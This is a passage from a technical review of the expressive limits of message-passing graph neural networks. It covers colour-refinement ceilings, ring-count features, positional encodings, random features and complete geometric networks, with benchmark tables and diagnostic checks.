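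Testing weak separation with activity cliffs requires pairs of molecules that are similar in structure but differ in potency by well more than the measurement error. The encoding needs checking first, because two molecules with the same input, such as mirror images in a plain bond graph, always have a separation ratio of zero. For the remaining pairs, the ratio on training data shows whether the model can represent the difference, and the ratio on new pairs shows whether it has learned to predict the difference for molecules it has not seen. The test should also include similar pairs with nearly equal potency, because a model that exaggerates every small change in structure could score well on cliffs alone.

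## Deciding whether the limit explains a model's errors

Activity cliffs show that a model can make large errors even on molecules it can tell apart. It is therefore worth checking whether message passing causes the errors before replacing a message-passing network with a more expressive one that needs more compute. This check takes up to four steps, and the first is often enough.

### From an error to its cause

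1. Compare the training fit with the accuracy ceiling. Train the network on the whole dataset and measure its accuracy on the same graphs. *Improving the Expressive Power of Graph Neural Network with Tinhofer Algorithm* (2021) uses training accuracy in this way, because overfitting is no concern when the only question is whether a network can fit the labels. If the accuracy is $A$ and the ceiling from the dataset audit is $C$, the limit forces a share $(1-C)/(1-A)$ of the errors. A fit above the ceiling means that the audit does not match the network.

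2. See where the errors are. Compare the error rate on graphs that share their colour counts with a differently labelled graph to the rate on all other graphs. Form the groups from the training and test sets together, because a test molecule may collide with a training molecule. Exact copies of training graphs need a separate count, since a model can get them right by looking up the label. *Understanding Isomorphism Bias in Graph Data Sets* (2019) raises this concern and scores a model separately on such copies.

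3. Add one feature that separates the collisions. For decalin and bicyclopentyl, this could be the molecule's number of five-membered rings, which is zero for decalin and two for bicyclopentyl. Fast algorithms for counting small patterns already exist. A NeurIPS meta-review of a paper on substructure counting asked why one shouldn't simply use them to produce node features. The paper's authors replied that a network could learn which patterns matter, including their atom types.

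4. Retrain with a matched control. A ring count can help even without collisions, because it saves the network from having to work out the rings. A suitable control replaces each molecule's count with the average over all molecules that have the same colour counts after as many rounds as the network has layers. Decalin and bicyclopentyl would both get the value 1, while a molecule alone in its group would keep its own value. Everything else about the network and its training stays the same.

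Suppose the average error is 0.50 without the feature, 0.20 with the control and 0.19 with the true counts. Separating the collisions then accounts for only 0.01 of the 0.31 improvement. The other 0.30 comes from giving the network information it could in principle have computed.

The Tinhofer paper uses a simpler control, removing only the layer that recolours nodes, which leaves an ordinary GIN. The full network fitted the training data better than the GIN, but this does not prove that greater expressiveness was the reason, because the extra layer may also have made training easier.

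### Zopf's fitting results

Zopf measured how well one-layer networks could fit the datasets from the audit. For comparison, Zopf gave an ordinary neural network (WL-MLP) the colour counts after one round of colour refinement, which is the information the ceiling assumes a network has. GCN is a graph convolutional network, and GAT is a network that uses attention.

| Dataset | Ceiling after 1 round | WL-MLP | GIN | GCN | GAT |
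|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCI1 | 99.54% | 99.54% | 99.34% | 97.27% | 96.23% |
| NCI109 | 99.73% | 99.69% | 88.08% | 76.86% | 78.63% |
| PROTEINS | 99.73% | 99.73% | 92.63% | 76.55% | 76.91% |
| MUTAG | 95.74% | 95.74% | 100% | 90.96% | 91.49% |
| IMDB-B | 88.60% | 88.60% | 73.70% | 66.00% | 51.00% |
| REDDIT-M-5K | 100% | 59.67% | 57.33% | 50.59% | 21.06% |

NCI109 contains 4,127 molecules. GIN got about 492 of them wrong, but the limit forces only 11 errors, or about 2% of GIN's total. WL-MLP made about 13 errors with the same structural information, so that information was enough to classify nearly all the molecules correctly. GIN's other errors, roughly 481, must have another cause.

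Three rounds of colour refinement separate all the non-isomorphic graphs in NCI109, which raises the ceiling to 99.88%. Six of those 11 errors could therefore be avoided without a more expressive network. The other five come from identical graphs with different labels.

The poor fit on NCI109 is probably due to training. NCI1 has almost the same number of molecules, atom types and classes, and nearly the same ceiling, yet GIN fitted 99.34% of NCI1. Zopf notes that gradient descent does not guarantee the best weights, and that better training might improve the results. Longer training, wider layers or several random starts would therefore be the next things to try on NCI109.

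GAT scores low on the two-class dataset IMDB-B for a different reason. The graphs have no node labels, and attention weights add up to one, so the network loses the structure just as a network that takes means does. The colour-refinement ceiling is far above what such a network can reach. This loss is a real limit of the architecture, but replacing the weighted average with a sum removes it.

The MUTAG result for GIN exceeds the ceiling, which should be impossible for a network with one round of message passing. Even with two rounds, the ceiling is only 99.47%. Either the network had more layers or inputs than those assumed in the audit, or the reported result is wrong.

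Zopf concludes that popular networks such as GIN can fit most of the datasets. This overstates the results, because GIN came within one percentage point of the ceiling on only three of the 11 datasets, leaving MUTAG aside. But the results support the main conclusion that limited expressiveness does not explain these networks' poor fit. On REDDIT-M-5K, even WL-MLP fitted less than 60% of the graphs, although its input could separate them perfectly.

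### The case that the limit seldom matters

Kemper and colleagues argue that research on more expressive networks depends on two doubtful assumptions, one of which is that expressiveness describes what trained networks can do. The proofs show only that suitable weights exist, but real networks lose information as they process a graph. Proving that a task is possible also doesn't show how hard it is to learn.

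The other assumption is that real tasks require more than colour refinement. Kemper and colleagues object that separating all possible graphs is the hardest possible task, while many applications only need to combine local information. The known counterexamples are rare, and node features often distinguish graphs that would look the same from structure alone. Molecules are also a restricted family of graphs, in which each atom has few bonds.

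To show that expressiveness can't explain differences in performance, Kemper and colleagues gave every node in a graph a unique label and asked networks to list the labels on a given node's ring. With unique labels, colour refinement separates all non-isomorphic graphs after one round, yet some networks did far better than others.

Message passing complexity helps to explain why. An ordinary network detects a node's ring when the node's own label comes back to it. If every node has four neighbours, the label gets through each step with probability 1/5, so it gets round a six-membered ring with probability $(1/5)^6 = 1/15{,}625$. FragNet adds a node for every ring. A label reaches that node with probability 1/6 and goes from there to the receiving node with probability 1/6, so it completes both steps with probability 1/36.

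The same ordering appeared on ZINC, where models predict a solubility score that partly depends on rings. The complexities below are for six-membered rings in ZINC molecules. GSN receives ring counts as features, and CIN keeps a vector for each ring.

| Network | Complexity of the ring task | Average error on ZINC |
|---|---|---|
| GIN | 7.3 | 0.53 |
| GraphSAGE | 7.3 | 0.40 |
| GCN | 7.3 | 0.37 |
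| GSN | 3.6 | 0.12 |
| FragNet | 3.2 | 0.078 |
| CIN | 2.9 | 0.077 |

Colour refinement already separates all the molecules in this selection from ZINC, so separating more graphs cannot explain the lower errors. GIN can separate more graphs than GCN but did worse. Kemper and colleagues attribute the gains to designs that make rings easier to detect. The networks differ in other ways too, so only a matched control would show how much of the gain comes from easier ring detection.

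More expressiveness can also increase overfitting. *Labeling Trick* (2020) argues that exact isomorphism is rare in real graphs and that methods aimed at it are more likely to overfit. It proposes comparing only nodes' surroundings up to a chosen distance. In experiments in *Graph Representational Learning* (2025), moderately expressive models had the lowest test error, while the most expressive ones did worse on new graphs. The paper's explanation is that a model's expressiveness should match how closely the labels depend on structure.

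*The Isomorphism Trap* (2026) makes a similar case for node classification, where a model labels each node in a graph. It gives three arguments:

- When nodes have varied features, colour refinement mixes features with structure and no longer measures structure alone.
- Nodes in equivalent positions may need different labels, and nodes in different positions may need the same one.
- Message passing spreads information through a graph, and what a task needs is sensitivity to the relevant structure.

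The theorem still holds, including for nodes with features. Even a more expressive network that ignores node numbering must give the same label to two nodes that are equivalent in both structure and features. But the evidence from common datasets supports the paper's conclusion. *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Measurement Modeling* reports ceilings of 100% for Cora and PubMed and 99.97% for CiteSeer, three networks of scientific papers linked by citations. The shortfall in CiteSeer is one paper out of 3,327, and the collisions there come from duplicate entries.

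### Properties that depend on rings and other patterns

The limit may explain errors on properties that depend on small patterns, such as rings. Chen, Villar and colleagues proved in *Can Graph Neural Networks Count Substructures?* (2020) that message passing cannot count the induced copies of any connected pattern with three or more nodes. A copy is induced if the graph has no extra edges between its nodes. For example, a three-node path inside a triangle is not induced, because an edge also joins its ends. Networks that work on groups of $k$ nodes can count induced patterns of up to $k$ nodes even before training, according to *Counting Substructures with Higher-Order Graph Neural Networks* (2020).

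Yet ordinary networks often count patterns well in practice. Pellizzoni, Schulz and Borgwardt (2025), in *Graph Neural Networks Can (Often) Count Substructures*, trained a simple message-passing network to count four patterns in each of seven molecular datasets, with only atom types as node features. Its scores on test molecules ranged from 0.859 to 1.000, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

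The impossibility proof relies on pairs of graphs that have the same colour counts but contain the pattern a different number of times. If a dataset has no such pairs, a network could in principle memorise the count for every graph, but it would not learn a rule for new graphs. Pellizzoni and colleagues therefore look for a stronger condition on single atoms. They call a dataset $(\ell,k)$-identifiable if an atom's colour after $\ell$ rounds always determines everything within $k$ bonds of it.

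In such a dataset, a network with $\ell$ layers can recognise each atom's surroundings from its colour, look up how many copies of the pattern belong to that atom, and add up the counts. This works for any pattern that has a node within $k$ steps of all its other nodes. The amount of training data needed depends on the number of different colours, not on the number or size of the graphs.

A six-membered ring requires $k = 3$. The table shows the share of molecules in which the condition holds for every atom.

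| Dataset | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers | 6 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenicity | 12.0% | 67.3% | 94.9% | 99.3% |
| ZINC | 5.4% | 78.1% | 97.0% | 99.8% |
| Peptides-func | 0.4% | 14.3% | 55.1% | 90.7% |
| PCQM-Contact | 0.6% | 37.3% | 84.1% | 97.3% |

Depth makes a large difference. A three-layer network that fails to count six-membered rings in ZINC may simply need two or three more layers.

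For patterns without rings, Pellizzoni and colleagues found a condition for counting copies that does not require the network to recognise their whole surroundings. A network counting chains of atoms may count a walk that returns to an earlier atom as a longer chain. It can avoid this error if the atoms it might confuse have different colours. They designed a counting procedure that uses colours in this way, and proved that a message-passing network can imitate it. In ZINC and in MCF-7, another molecular dataset, nearly all copies of the patterns they tested met the condition after three rounds. Some copies of certain patterns never meet it, and it is an open question why networks can still count these patterns approximately.

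Wang and Zhang warn that good counting scores on ordinary datasets can be misleading, because a network may rely on something that merely correlates with the pattern. For example, message passing can easily calculate the number of independent rings in a connected molecule, which is the number of bonds minus the number of atoms, plus one. This number is two for both decalin, which has two six-membered rings, and bicyclopentyl, which has two five-membered rings. If nearly all the rings in a dataset have six members, a network could use this number to count six-membered rings well without detecting ring size.

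Identifiability has the same weakness, because it depends on which molecules are in the dataset. The branching carbons of decalin and bicyclopentyl have the same colour after any number of rounds, but only those in bicyclopentyl have a five-membered ring within two bonds. Adding both molecules to a dataset therefore breaks the condition for $k = 2$ at every depth. Pairs like this show whether a network detects the ring itself.

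### Rare structures and searches

Average scores can hide the effect of the limit when collisions are rare but the resulting errors are serious. If one molecule in 10,000 is in a collision, and a wrong answer for it does 10,000 times as much damage as for any other, the collisions matter as much as the rest of the dataset. None of the usual benchmarks weights errors this way. One would have to weight each forced error by the damage it does before concluding that the limit is harmless.

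In some fields, the limit affects a large share of the inputs, as with the competition formulas in Peltonen and Wattenhofer's audit. In *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Measurement Modeling*, Subramonian and colleagues describe the extreme case, a task made up entirely of graphs that share colour counts but have different labels. A network that gives the same answer for all $m$ graphs in a group can get one of them right, so its best accuracy is $1/m$, not the 0% they state.

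Searches for new molecules or materials pose a further risk because they are meant to go beyond the training data. The results of Pellizzoni and colleagues apply to a given set of graphs, but a search may propose a structure outside that set that has the same colours as a very different one. The network must then give both the same score, as a distance-based network does for the degenerate water clusters. Such errors are therefore possible, but this argument doesn't establish how often they occur in searches.

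### Whether k-WL measures the right thing

Part of the disagreement comes from people defining expressiveness differently. Subramonian and colleagues surveyed 18 practitioners, 17 of whom had experience evaluating graph neural networks. When asked for a definition, 13 described the ability to tell non-isomorphic graphs apart, and six described the ability to approximate any function on graphs. Ten said expressiveness includes giving similar graphs similar representations, and eight said it doesn't.

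On a scale from 1 to 6, the respondents rated expressiveness 3.6 on average for its relevance to real tasks and 3.4 for how much it reveals about performance. They gave generalisation a higher priority (5.0) than expressiveness (4.2). The ten-to-eight split shows that experts disagree, but 18 people are too few to establish which view is more common.

Subramonian and colleagues argue that $k$-WL is a poor measure of what many of these people mean. It always gives the same result for the same architecture, but it ignores the learned weights and usually the number and width of the layers. It also does not measure how similar two graphs are. A hexagon is one edge change away from a chain and four away from two triangles, but colour refinement separates it only from the chain. They do accept $k$-WL as a suitable measure of the ability to count patterns.

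They also compared trained GINs with colour refinement. On almost all the datasets, the similarity of two graphs' GIN representations was a better indicator of whether the graphs had the same label than the similarity of their colours. Training had evidently shaped the representations to suit the labels.

Subramonian and colleagues propose calling a network expressive for a task if it does well on a benchmark for that task. This definition is useful for choosing a model, but benchmark scores depend on training and generalisation as well as expressiveness, so one cannot tell from a low score which of the three failed. The $k$-WL tests are better suited to finding the cause, because they identify errors that no choice of weights can avoid.

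### Evidence that would settle the question for a task

Most of these disagreements concern different datasets and different uses, so one can settle them only for a particular task.

| Question | Evidence to collect | Result that points to the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Does the limit cause the current errors? | training fit and ceiling | the fit reaches a ceiling that is too low, and identical graphs do not explain it |
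| Why do ring features help? | true counts and group averages, in otherwise identical networks | the true counts give a lower error |
| Can the network count the relevant pattern? | identifiability at the network's depth, and pairs with equal colours but different counts | atoms share colours at every depth, and their surroundings contain different numbers of the pattern |
| Do rare collisions matter? | forced errors multiplied by their cost | they make up a large part of the total cost |
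| Will a search run into the limit? | an audit of the proposed structures and their possible twins | structures with the same colours have different true values |

For a search, the reference values should come from experiments or detailed calculations, because the network gives the same score to structures it cannot tell apart. The audit also needs repeating as the search continues, because each round can add structures that were not in the previous one.

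## Choosing a more expressive model and checking the gain

If the checks show that message passing limits a model, the fix that needs the least computation is usually to give the network the missing information as an extra input. Other fixes store a vector for every pair or triple of nodes instead of one per node, which takes far more time and memory.

### Ring counts as features

An ordinary message-passing network can receive, along with each node's features $x_v$, the number of copies of chosen patterns $P_1, \ldots, P_r$ that contain the node:

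$$\tilde{x}_v = \big(x_v,\; \mathrm{cnt}(P_1, G; v),\; \ldots,\; \mathrm{cnt}(P_r, G; v)\big).$$

The matching test is colour refinement with these counts in the starting colours.

Decalin and bicyclopentyl can be told apart by giving each carbon an input feature that counts the five-membered rings it lies on. The count is 0 for every carbon in decalin and 1 for every carbon in bicyclopentyl, so the molecules differ before any message passing. The same feature separates decaprismane, which has no five-membered rings, from dodecahedrane, where every carbon lies on three.

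Counting five-membered rings doesn't remove every collision of this kind. Two six-membered rings joined by a bond and two seven-membered rings that share a bond both have twelve carbons, and colour refinement can't distinguish them for the same reason it can't distinguish decalin from bicyclopentyl. Neither contains a five-membered ring, so the count is zero for both. A count of six-membered rings would separate both pairs, so it helps to choose the patterns based on the collisions that the dataset audit found.

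The counting happens once, before training. If no atom has more than four neighbours, at most $4 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 = 108$ paths of four bonds start at any atom, and a program only has to check whether each path ends next to its starting point. Counting large patterns in dense graphs takes much longer, because the time to search all groups of $p$ nodes in a graph of $n$ nodes grows as $n^p$.

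### Positional encodings and what truncation loses

One can also describe how nodes lie relative to one another instead of counting a chosen pattern. Walk encodings give the number of walks of each length between two nodes. Spectral encodings use the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the Laplacian, the matrix with each node's number of neighbours on the diagonal and $-1$ for each edge. In their complete forms, both kinds separate more graphs than colour refinement and fewer than 3-WL. The time needed to compute them grows as $n^3$, so in practice people keep only the first $k$ walk lengths or eigenvalues. For spectral encodings, this reduces the storage to about $kn^2$ numbers.

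Flora and colleagues show that a truncated spectral encoding can miss differences that even colour refinement detects. In their example, each graph consists of four copies of a ten-node graph in a row, with every node joined to its counterpart in the next copy. In the first graph, each copy is complete. In the second, each copy has two groups of five nodes, with each node joined to all five in the opposite group. Colour refinement separates the graphs in one round, because nodes have 10 or 11 neighbours in the first and 6 or 7 in the second.

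Each Laplacian eigenvalue of such a graph is the sum of an eigenvalue of the row and an eigenvalue of the copy. The row has eigenvalues 0, 0.59, 2 and 3.41. A complete copy has eigenvalues 0 and 10, and a copy of the other type has 0, 5 and 10. The four smallest sums are therefore 0, 0.59, 2 and 3.41 in both graphs, with the same eigenvectors, so a transformer that receives only these eigenvalues and eigenvectors cannot tell the graphs apart. The fifth eigenvalue would separate them, since it is 10 in the graph with complete copies and 5 in the other. Flora and colleagues prove that similar pairs exist even when $k$ grows in proportion to the number of nodes.

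Truncated walks fail on different graphs. One ring of 40 nodes and two rings of 20 have the same counts for all walks of up to nine steps. The spectral encoding for eigenvalue zero separates them because it shows which nodes belong to the same connected piece. Flora and colleagues therefore recommend combining different kinds of encodings, and mixtures did better than any single kind in their tests on real data. Walks of five steps are enough to tell decalin from bicyclopentyl, since only bicyclopentyl has five-step walks that return to their start.

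Keeping more eigenvectors is not always better. In experiments with a GIN in *When Do Graph Foundation Models Transfer?* (2026), the test error was high with few eigenvectors, lowest with an intermediate number and higher again with more, especially on graphs larger than those in training. The paper's explanation is that eigenvectors become unstable when their eigenvalues lie close together. Its bound on how much noise in the graph changes the encoding grows as

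$$\sqrt{k}\,\max_{\ell \le k} \frac{1}{\gamma_\ell},$$

where $\gamma_\ell$ is the gap around eigenvalue $\ell$. Adding eigenvectors can only raise this bound. The comparison stops at $k = 64$, because many networks with more eigenvectors failed to train properly.

### Random features and node identifiers

If every atom receives a random number as a feature, messages can be traced to the atoms they came from. The model can then detect when a branching carbon's number returns to it around the ring after five steps, which happens in bicyclopentyl but never in decalin.

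Using random numbers adds almost no computation per run, but the output depends on which numbers are drawn. Only the average over many draws is the same for every numbering of a graph, so a reliable prediction takes several runs. Fixed identifiers, such as the atom's position in the file, are worse because renumbering the atoms can change the prediction, and repeating the run doesn't average that change away.

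A network may also learn to ignore the numbers. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues trained networks to decide whether a node belongs to a triangle, which plain message passing cannot detect. They then tested the networks on new graphs of the same type and on denser ones.

| Node features | Same type of graph | Denser graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 75.35% | 53.70% |
| Random | 74.87% | 57.02% |
| Random, with a penalty on changes | 88.45% | 78.20% |

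On the first test, random features gave no gain. When Bechler-Speicher and colleagues redrew the random numbers, the predictions hardly ever changed, so the network was not using them. The penalty in the last row is the squared difference between the last-layer vectors that two random draws produce for the same graph. It acts only at the end of the network because, as Bechler-Speicher and colleagues prove, a message-passing network that is insensitive to the numbers in every layer can compute only what it could compute without them. They also prove that a three-layer network can go beyond colour refinement even if its last layer is insensitive.

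When random features take only a few values, adding values can help much more than adding runs. Nerem and colleagues build large graphs from blocks that each contain a hexagon and a pair of triangles. A run fails if, in any block, all six nodes of the hexagon share a value and so do all six nodes of the triangles. With $q$ values, this has probability $q^{-10}$ per block, or 1 in 1,024 for two values and 1 in 10 billion for ten. In a graph with 10,000 blocks, only about 1 in 17,000 runs with two values would avoid this failure, while almost all runs with ten values would.

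Randomness can also enter through the order in which a network reads the graph. Some networks sample random walks and process each one as a sequence, like a sentence. Ito, Koutra and Wiens (2025), in *Random Search Neural Networks for Efficient and Expressive Graph Learning*, prove that such a network, without positional encodings, separates fewer graphs than message passing if its walks miss parts of the graph. They replace the walks with random depth-first searches, which go as far as possible along one path before turning back. Each search visits every node but leaves out some edges in rings. In a connected graph with $|E|$ edges and at most $d$ neighbours per node, the searches together cover every edge with probability at least $1-\delta$ if their number is at least

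$$\frac{\ln(|E|/\delta)}{\ln\big(d/(d-1)\big)}.$$

Decalin's carbon skeleton has 11 bonds and at most three neighbours per carbon, so 18 searches give a 99% chance of covering every bond. On molecular and protein benchmarks, Ito and colleagues' method matched or beat random-walk networks while using up to 16 times fewer sequences. Its output is again independent of the node numbering only on average.

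### Subgraphs, pairs and triples

A subgraph network avoids randomness by marking every node in its own copy of the graph, or of the region around that node. It runs message passing on every copy and combines the results. When the marked node is a branching carbon in bicyclopentyl, two of the atoms two bonds away are joined to each other because they close the five-membered ring, whereas in decalin no two such atoms are joined. Three rounds of message passing are enough to detect this difference.

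Networks that imitate 3-WL keep a vector for every ordered pair of nodes and combine pairs that share a node. They also separate decalin from bicyclopentyl, since 3-WL can count rings of up to seven atoms. Yang applies the same method to pairs of edges. The pairs are necessary, because ordinary message passing between edges instead of nodes separates fewer graphs than ordinary colour refinement, at least when all edges start with the same features.

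The table compares the computational requirements for a molecule with 50 atoms and 55 bonds. A message here means one vector or combination of vectors that enters an update.

| Method | Vectors stored | Messages per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Message passing, with or without ring counts | 50 | 110 |
| Random features | 50 per run | 110 per run |
| Transformer with pair encodings | 50, plus encodings for 2,500 pairs | 2,500 |
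| Subgraph network on whole copies | 2,500 | 5,500 |
| Pairs of atoms | 2,500 | 125,000 |
| Pairs of bonds | 3,025 | 166,375 |
| Triples of atoms | 125,000 | 6,250,000 |

A molecule has only slightly more bonds than atoms, so Yang's method needs about a third more computing resources than working with pairs of atoms. In a dense graph the difference is much larger. Going from pairs to triples multiplies both memory and computation by 50. For molecules, this increase would rarely be justified, because a ring count removes most collisions.

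### Adding geometry for atoms

A more expressive network that receives atom positions should remove the collisions that remain when every distance is available, such as the one between the hexagon and the two twisted triangles. Li and colleagues proved that marking each atom in turn is enough to remove all of them. Their network GeoNGNN does this, and it is complete if it has at least five layers, connects all atoms to each other and includes the whole structure in every copy.

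They used this result to show that three networks that work with angles, DimeNet, SphereNet and GemNet, can also be complete. These networks keep a vector for each pair of atoms and can imitate GeoNGNN, because an angle between two known distances gives the same information as the third distance. The proof again requires all atoms to be joined. It covers versions that ignore reflection, so "complete" here means able to tell apart any two structures that aren't mirror images.

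Equivariant networks such as MACE instead give each atom features that rotate with the structure. A feature of order $\ell$ contains $2\ell+1$ numbers, so keeping one feature of each order from 0 to $L$ takes $(L+1)^2$ numbers, which is 4 for $L=1$ and 16 for $L=3$. These networks are complete if the order is high enough, but Dym and colleagues describe the known estimates of the required order as unrealistically large. Li and colleagues found that both MACE and PaiNN, which uses only ordinary vectors, separated all 17 of their test pairs, but they point out that passing a finite set of pairs does not prove completeness.

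A network can also achieve completeness by building a coordinate system for every pair of atoms and describing all the other atoms in it. This requires features for $n^2$ pairs. Dym and colleagues' new network is also guaranteed to be complete, but it only needs features for single atoms.

### A complete network in four steps

We place the centre of the structure at the origin. Atom $i$ has position $\mathbf{x}_i$, distance $r_i$ from the centre and properties $\mathbf{q}_i$, such as its element. The network works as follows.

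1. Each atom collects quantities that do not change under rotation:

$$\mathbf{h}_i = \phi_0\big(\mathbf{q}_i, r_i, \{\!\!\{(\mathbf{q}_j, r_j, \mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}_j)\}\!\!\}\big).$$

2. Each atom forms two vectors by adding up the positions of all atoms. The learned weights $a_{ij}$ and $b_{ij}$ depend on the results of step 1 for both atoms and on the dot product of their positions:

$$\mathbf{y}_{i,1} = \mathbf{x}_i + \sum_j a_{ij}\,\mathbf{x}_j, \qquad \mathbf{y}_{i,2} = \mathbf{x}_i + \sum_j b_{ij}\,\mathbf{x}_j.$$

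3. These two vectors and their cross product $\mathbf{y}_{i,1}\times\mathbf{y}_{i,2}$ act as three axes. The network records the lengths of the two vectors, their dot product, and the dot product of each atom's position with all three axes.

4. It pools the results over all atoms, ignoring their order.

If the two vectors at some atom point along different lines, the recorded numbers determine the position of every other atom, so the structure can be rebuilt up to rotation. Completeness is hard to prove when no atom has two such vectors.

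To analyse that case, Dym and colleagues merge all atoms that lie in the same direction from the centre into one point on a sphere, and give the point a colour that records their distances and properties. The network can give different weights to points that differ in colour or in their dot product with $\mathbf{x}_i$. The two vectors therefore stay on one line only if, for every atom $i$, every colour $q$ and every value $t$, the sum

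$$\sum_{j:\; \mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{x}_j = t,\;\; \mathbf{q}_j = q} \mathbf{x}_j$$

lies on the line through the centre and $\mathbf{x}_i$.

Sets of points with this kind of balance are rare. John Leech classified them in 1957: regular polygons around the centre, the same polygons with a point added at each pole, and 16 arrangements made from the corners, edge midpoints and face centres of the Platonic solids. The dot products between points show which arrangement it is. Dym and colleagues then checked that the network can also separate different colourings of the same arrangement, using exact computer arithmetic for the 16 Platonic cases. They developed the proof with the language model Astra 6.

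The hexagon and the twisted triangles show how this works when the axes fail in one structure. In both, every corner is at distance 1 from the centre and has dot product 1/2 with two other corners. Suppose the network gives those two weight 1 and all others weight 0. In the hexagon, the two positions add up to $\mathbf{x}_i$, so $\mathbf{y}_{i,1} = 2\mathbf{x}_i$ has length 2. In the other structure, the two are the remaining corners of the same triangle, so $\mathbf{y}_{i,1}$ is the sum of all three corners and has length $\sqrt{6} \approx 2.45$. The lengths alone separate the two structures, even though the hexagon is balanced and has no usable axes.

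Almost every choice of weights separates a given pair of structures, but separating all structures with a single set of weights requires several parallel copies of the network. For 20 atoms with one property each, the theorem requires 161 copies, or fewer if the data vary in fewer ways. The network also distinguishes a structure from its mirror image, unless one averages the output over both.

Dym and colleagues have so far tested the network only on the 21 difficult pairs, not on real molecules. Narrow layers trained less reliably. With width 8, the network succeeded in 96 of 100 runs on the single pairs and 38 of 40 on the swapped-distance pairs. It generally needed more training than GeoNGNN. The proof may still help existing networks, since Dym and colleagues used it to show that a slightly modified version of SEGNN, an older equivariant network, is complete with four layers and only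 numbers and vectors as features.

### Whether more power improves predictions

Li and colleagues compared networks on revised MD17, a set of simulated movements of small molecules. The table gives average errors in the predicted forces, in kcal/mol/Å.

| Network | Aspirin | Ethanol | Naphthalene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distances only | 0.486 | 0.077 | 0.414 |
| PaiNN | 0.371 | 0.231 | 0.083 |
| DimeNet | 0.355 | 0.186 | 0.111 |
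| GeoNGNN | 0.172 | 0.048 | 0.038 |
| MACE | 0.152 | 0.048 | 0.037 |

Over the ten molecules, the distance-based network's errors were on average 8.6 times those of GeoNGNN. Completeness cannot explain most of this gap, because a distance-based network fails only on exactly symmetric structures, which a moving molecule almost never forms. The distance-based network also beat DimeNet, which can be complete, on ethanol. Marking an atom probably makes angles and shapes easier to learn, even where distances already determine them.

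Kemper and colleagues also found much lower errors on ZINC for networks with built-in information about rings in the molecular graphs, although colour refinement already separates those molecules. Their task of listing the labels on a ring comes closer to a controlled comparison, because their GSN was a GCN with ring counts added. If each node has $r$ neighbours, they prove that the message passing complexity for a ring of size $s$ is at least $s \ln r$ for the GCN and at most $\lceil s/2\rceil \ln(r+1)$ for GSN. For six-membered rings and four neighbours, these bounds are 8.3 and 4.8. With ring counts, each label has to travel at most halfway around the ring instead of all the way. GSN also did better than the GCN in training, both on random graphs and on ZINC molecules.

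Extra power can also make predictions worse. Franks, Morris and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Weisfeiler-Leman at the margin*, with classifiers that use colour counts directly. Each graph is a point in space, and the margin $\lambda$ is half the gap between the two classes. If all points lie in a ball of radius $r$, the number of examples needed for learning grows with $r^2/\lambda^2$. Adding subgraph counts moves points apart. The margin is sure to grow if the smallest increase in squared distance between points in different classes exceeds the largest increase between points in the same class, but otherwise it may shrink.

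They tested this on two sets of proteins by adding cycles of three and four nodes.

| Features | ENZYMES, training | ENZYMES, test | PROTEINS, training | PROTEINS, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour counts | 90.4% | 34.1% | 79.9% | 68.1% |
| With cycles | 97.5% | 40.6% | 90.5% | 65.2% |

Adding cycles improved the fit on both datasets, but test accuracy fell on PROTEINS, a sign of overfitting. The margin only partly explains these results. It fell from 0.090 to 0.056 on PROTEINS, but it also fell slightly on ENZYMES, where test accuracy rose. An informative feature can evidently help even when the margin does not grow.

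*Graph Representational Learning* gives a bound that depends on how the labels relate to structure. In simplified form, it is

$$\text{test error} \;\le\; \text{training error} + \text{complexity term} + C\,\xi,$$

where the training error also counts correct answers with too small a margin, and $\xi$ is the largest distance from any test graph to its nearest training graph. The distance compares the same structures that the network can detect. Without ring counts, the distance between decalin and bicyclopentyl is zero, so a network trained on one would be expected to do well on the other. With ring counts the distance is positive. That is appropriate for a property that depends on ring size, but for molecular mass it only makes a familiar molecule look new. The bound's values were around 10,000 for an error that cannot exceed 1, so it offers a way to think about the trade-off and no guarantee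 for a particular model.

The paper also tested networks on random graphs, each labeled by whether its number of three- and four-node cycles was above the median. All the networks fitted the training data with more than 99% accuracy.

| Network | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain message passing | 84.9% |
| With cycles of 3 nodes | 86.6% |
| With cycles of 3 and 4 nodes | 97.9% |
| With cycles of 3 to 7 nodes | 96.6% |
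| Subgraph network | 86.2% |
| Folklore network on pairs of nodes | 84.5% |

The best network unsurprisingly succeeded, because it received the counts that determine the label. The network on pairs did no better than plain message passing, even though it could in principle compute those counts. Adding counts of longer cycles, which had no bearing on the label, lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point. When the relevant pattern is known, supplying it directly therefore takes less computation and is more reliable than relying on a more powerful architecture to find it.

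### Checks after the change

1. Rerun the pairs that failed before, first with a new network trained on each pair and then with the finished model. Include pairs that the chosen feature was not designed for, such as the joined six-membered and fused seven-membered rings. Calculate the separation ratios as well.

2. Renumber the atoms and repeat all the preprocessing. Ring-finding programs can introduce a dependence on the numbering. Cubane, a cube of eight carbons, has six four-membered rings, but its 12 bonds and 8 atoms give only $12 - 8 + 1 = 5$ independent ones. A program that lists only a smallest set of independent rings must leave one out, and which one may depend on the order of the atoms. Eigenvectors have a similar problem, because reversing all the signs of an eigenvector gives an equally valid one. Flora and colleagues use projections onto the eigenvectors' spaces, which do not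 have this ambiguity.

3. For a network with random features, redraw the numbers many times and record how often the prediction changes. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues did this 10,000 times per node. The test graphs need this check as well as the training graphs, because they proved that a network can be insensitive to the numbers on one set and sensitive on another. A prediction that never changes is good only if the network also separates the pairs that failed before. Otherwise it may be ignoring the numbers.

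4. Compare the error on held-out data with a control of the same size. For ring counts, the control receives the average count within each colour group, as in the test for whether collisions cause the errors. For random features, it receives a constant in their place. For a subgraph network that copies the whole graph, one can remove the mark and leave everything else alone. All copies are then identical, so the control has the same weights and running time but can separate no more than ordinary message passing. A network on pairs has no such simple control, so the baseline should get as many weights and as much training time and tuning.

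5. Repeat both runs with several random seeds on the same split of the data. On MUTAG, adding cycles of three and four nodes raised the accuracy in Franks and colleagues' experiments from 83.7% to 84.7%, but results varied by about two points between runs, so this is not good evidence of a gain.

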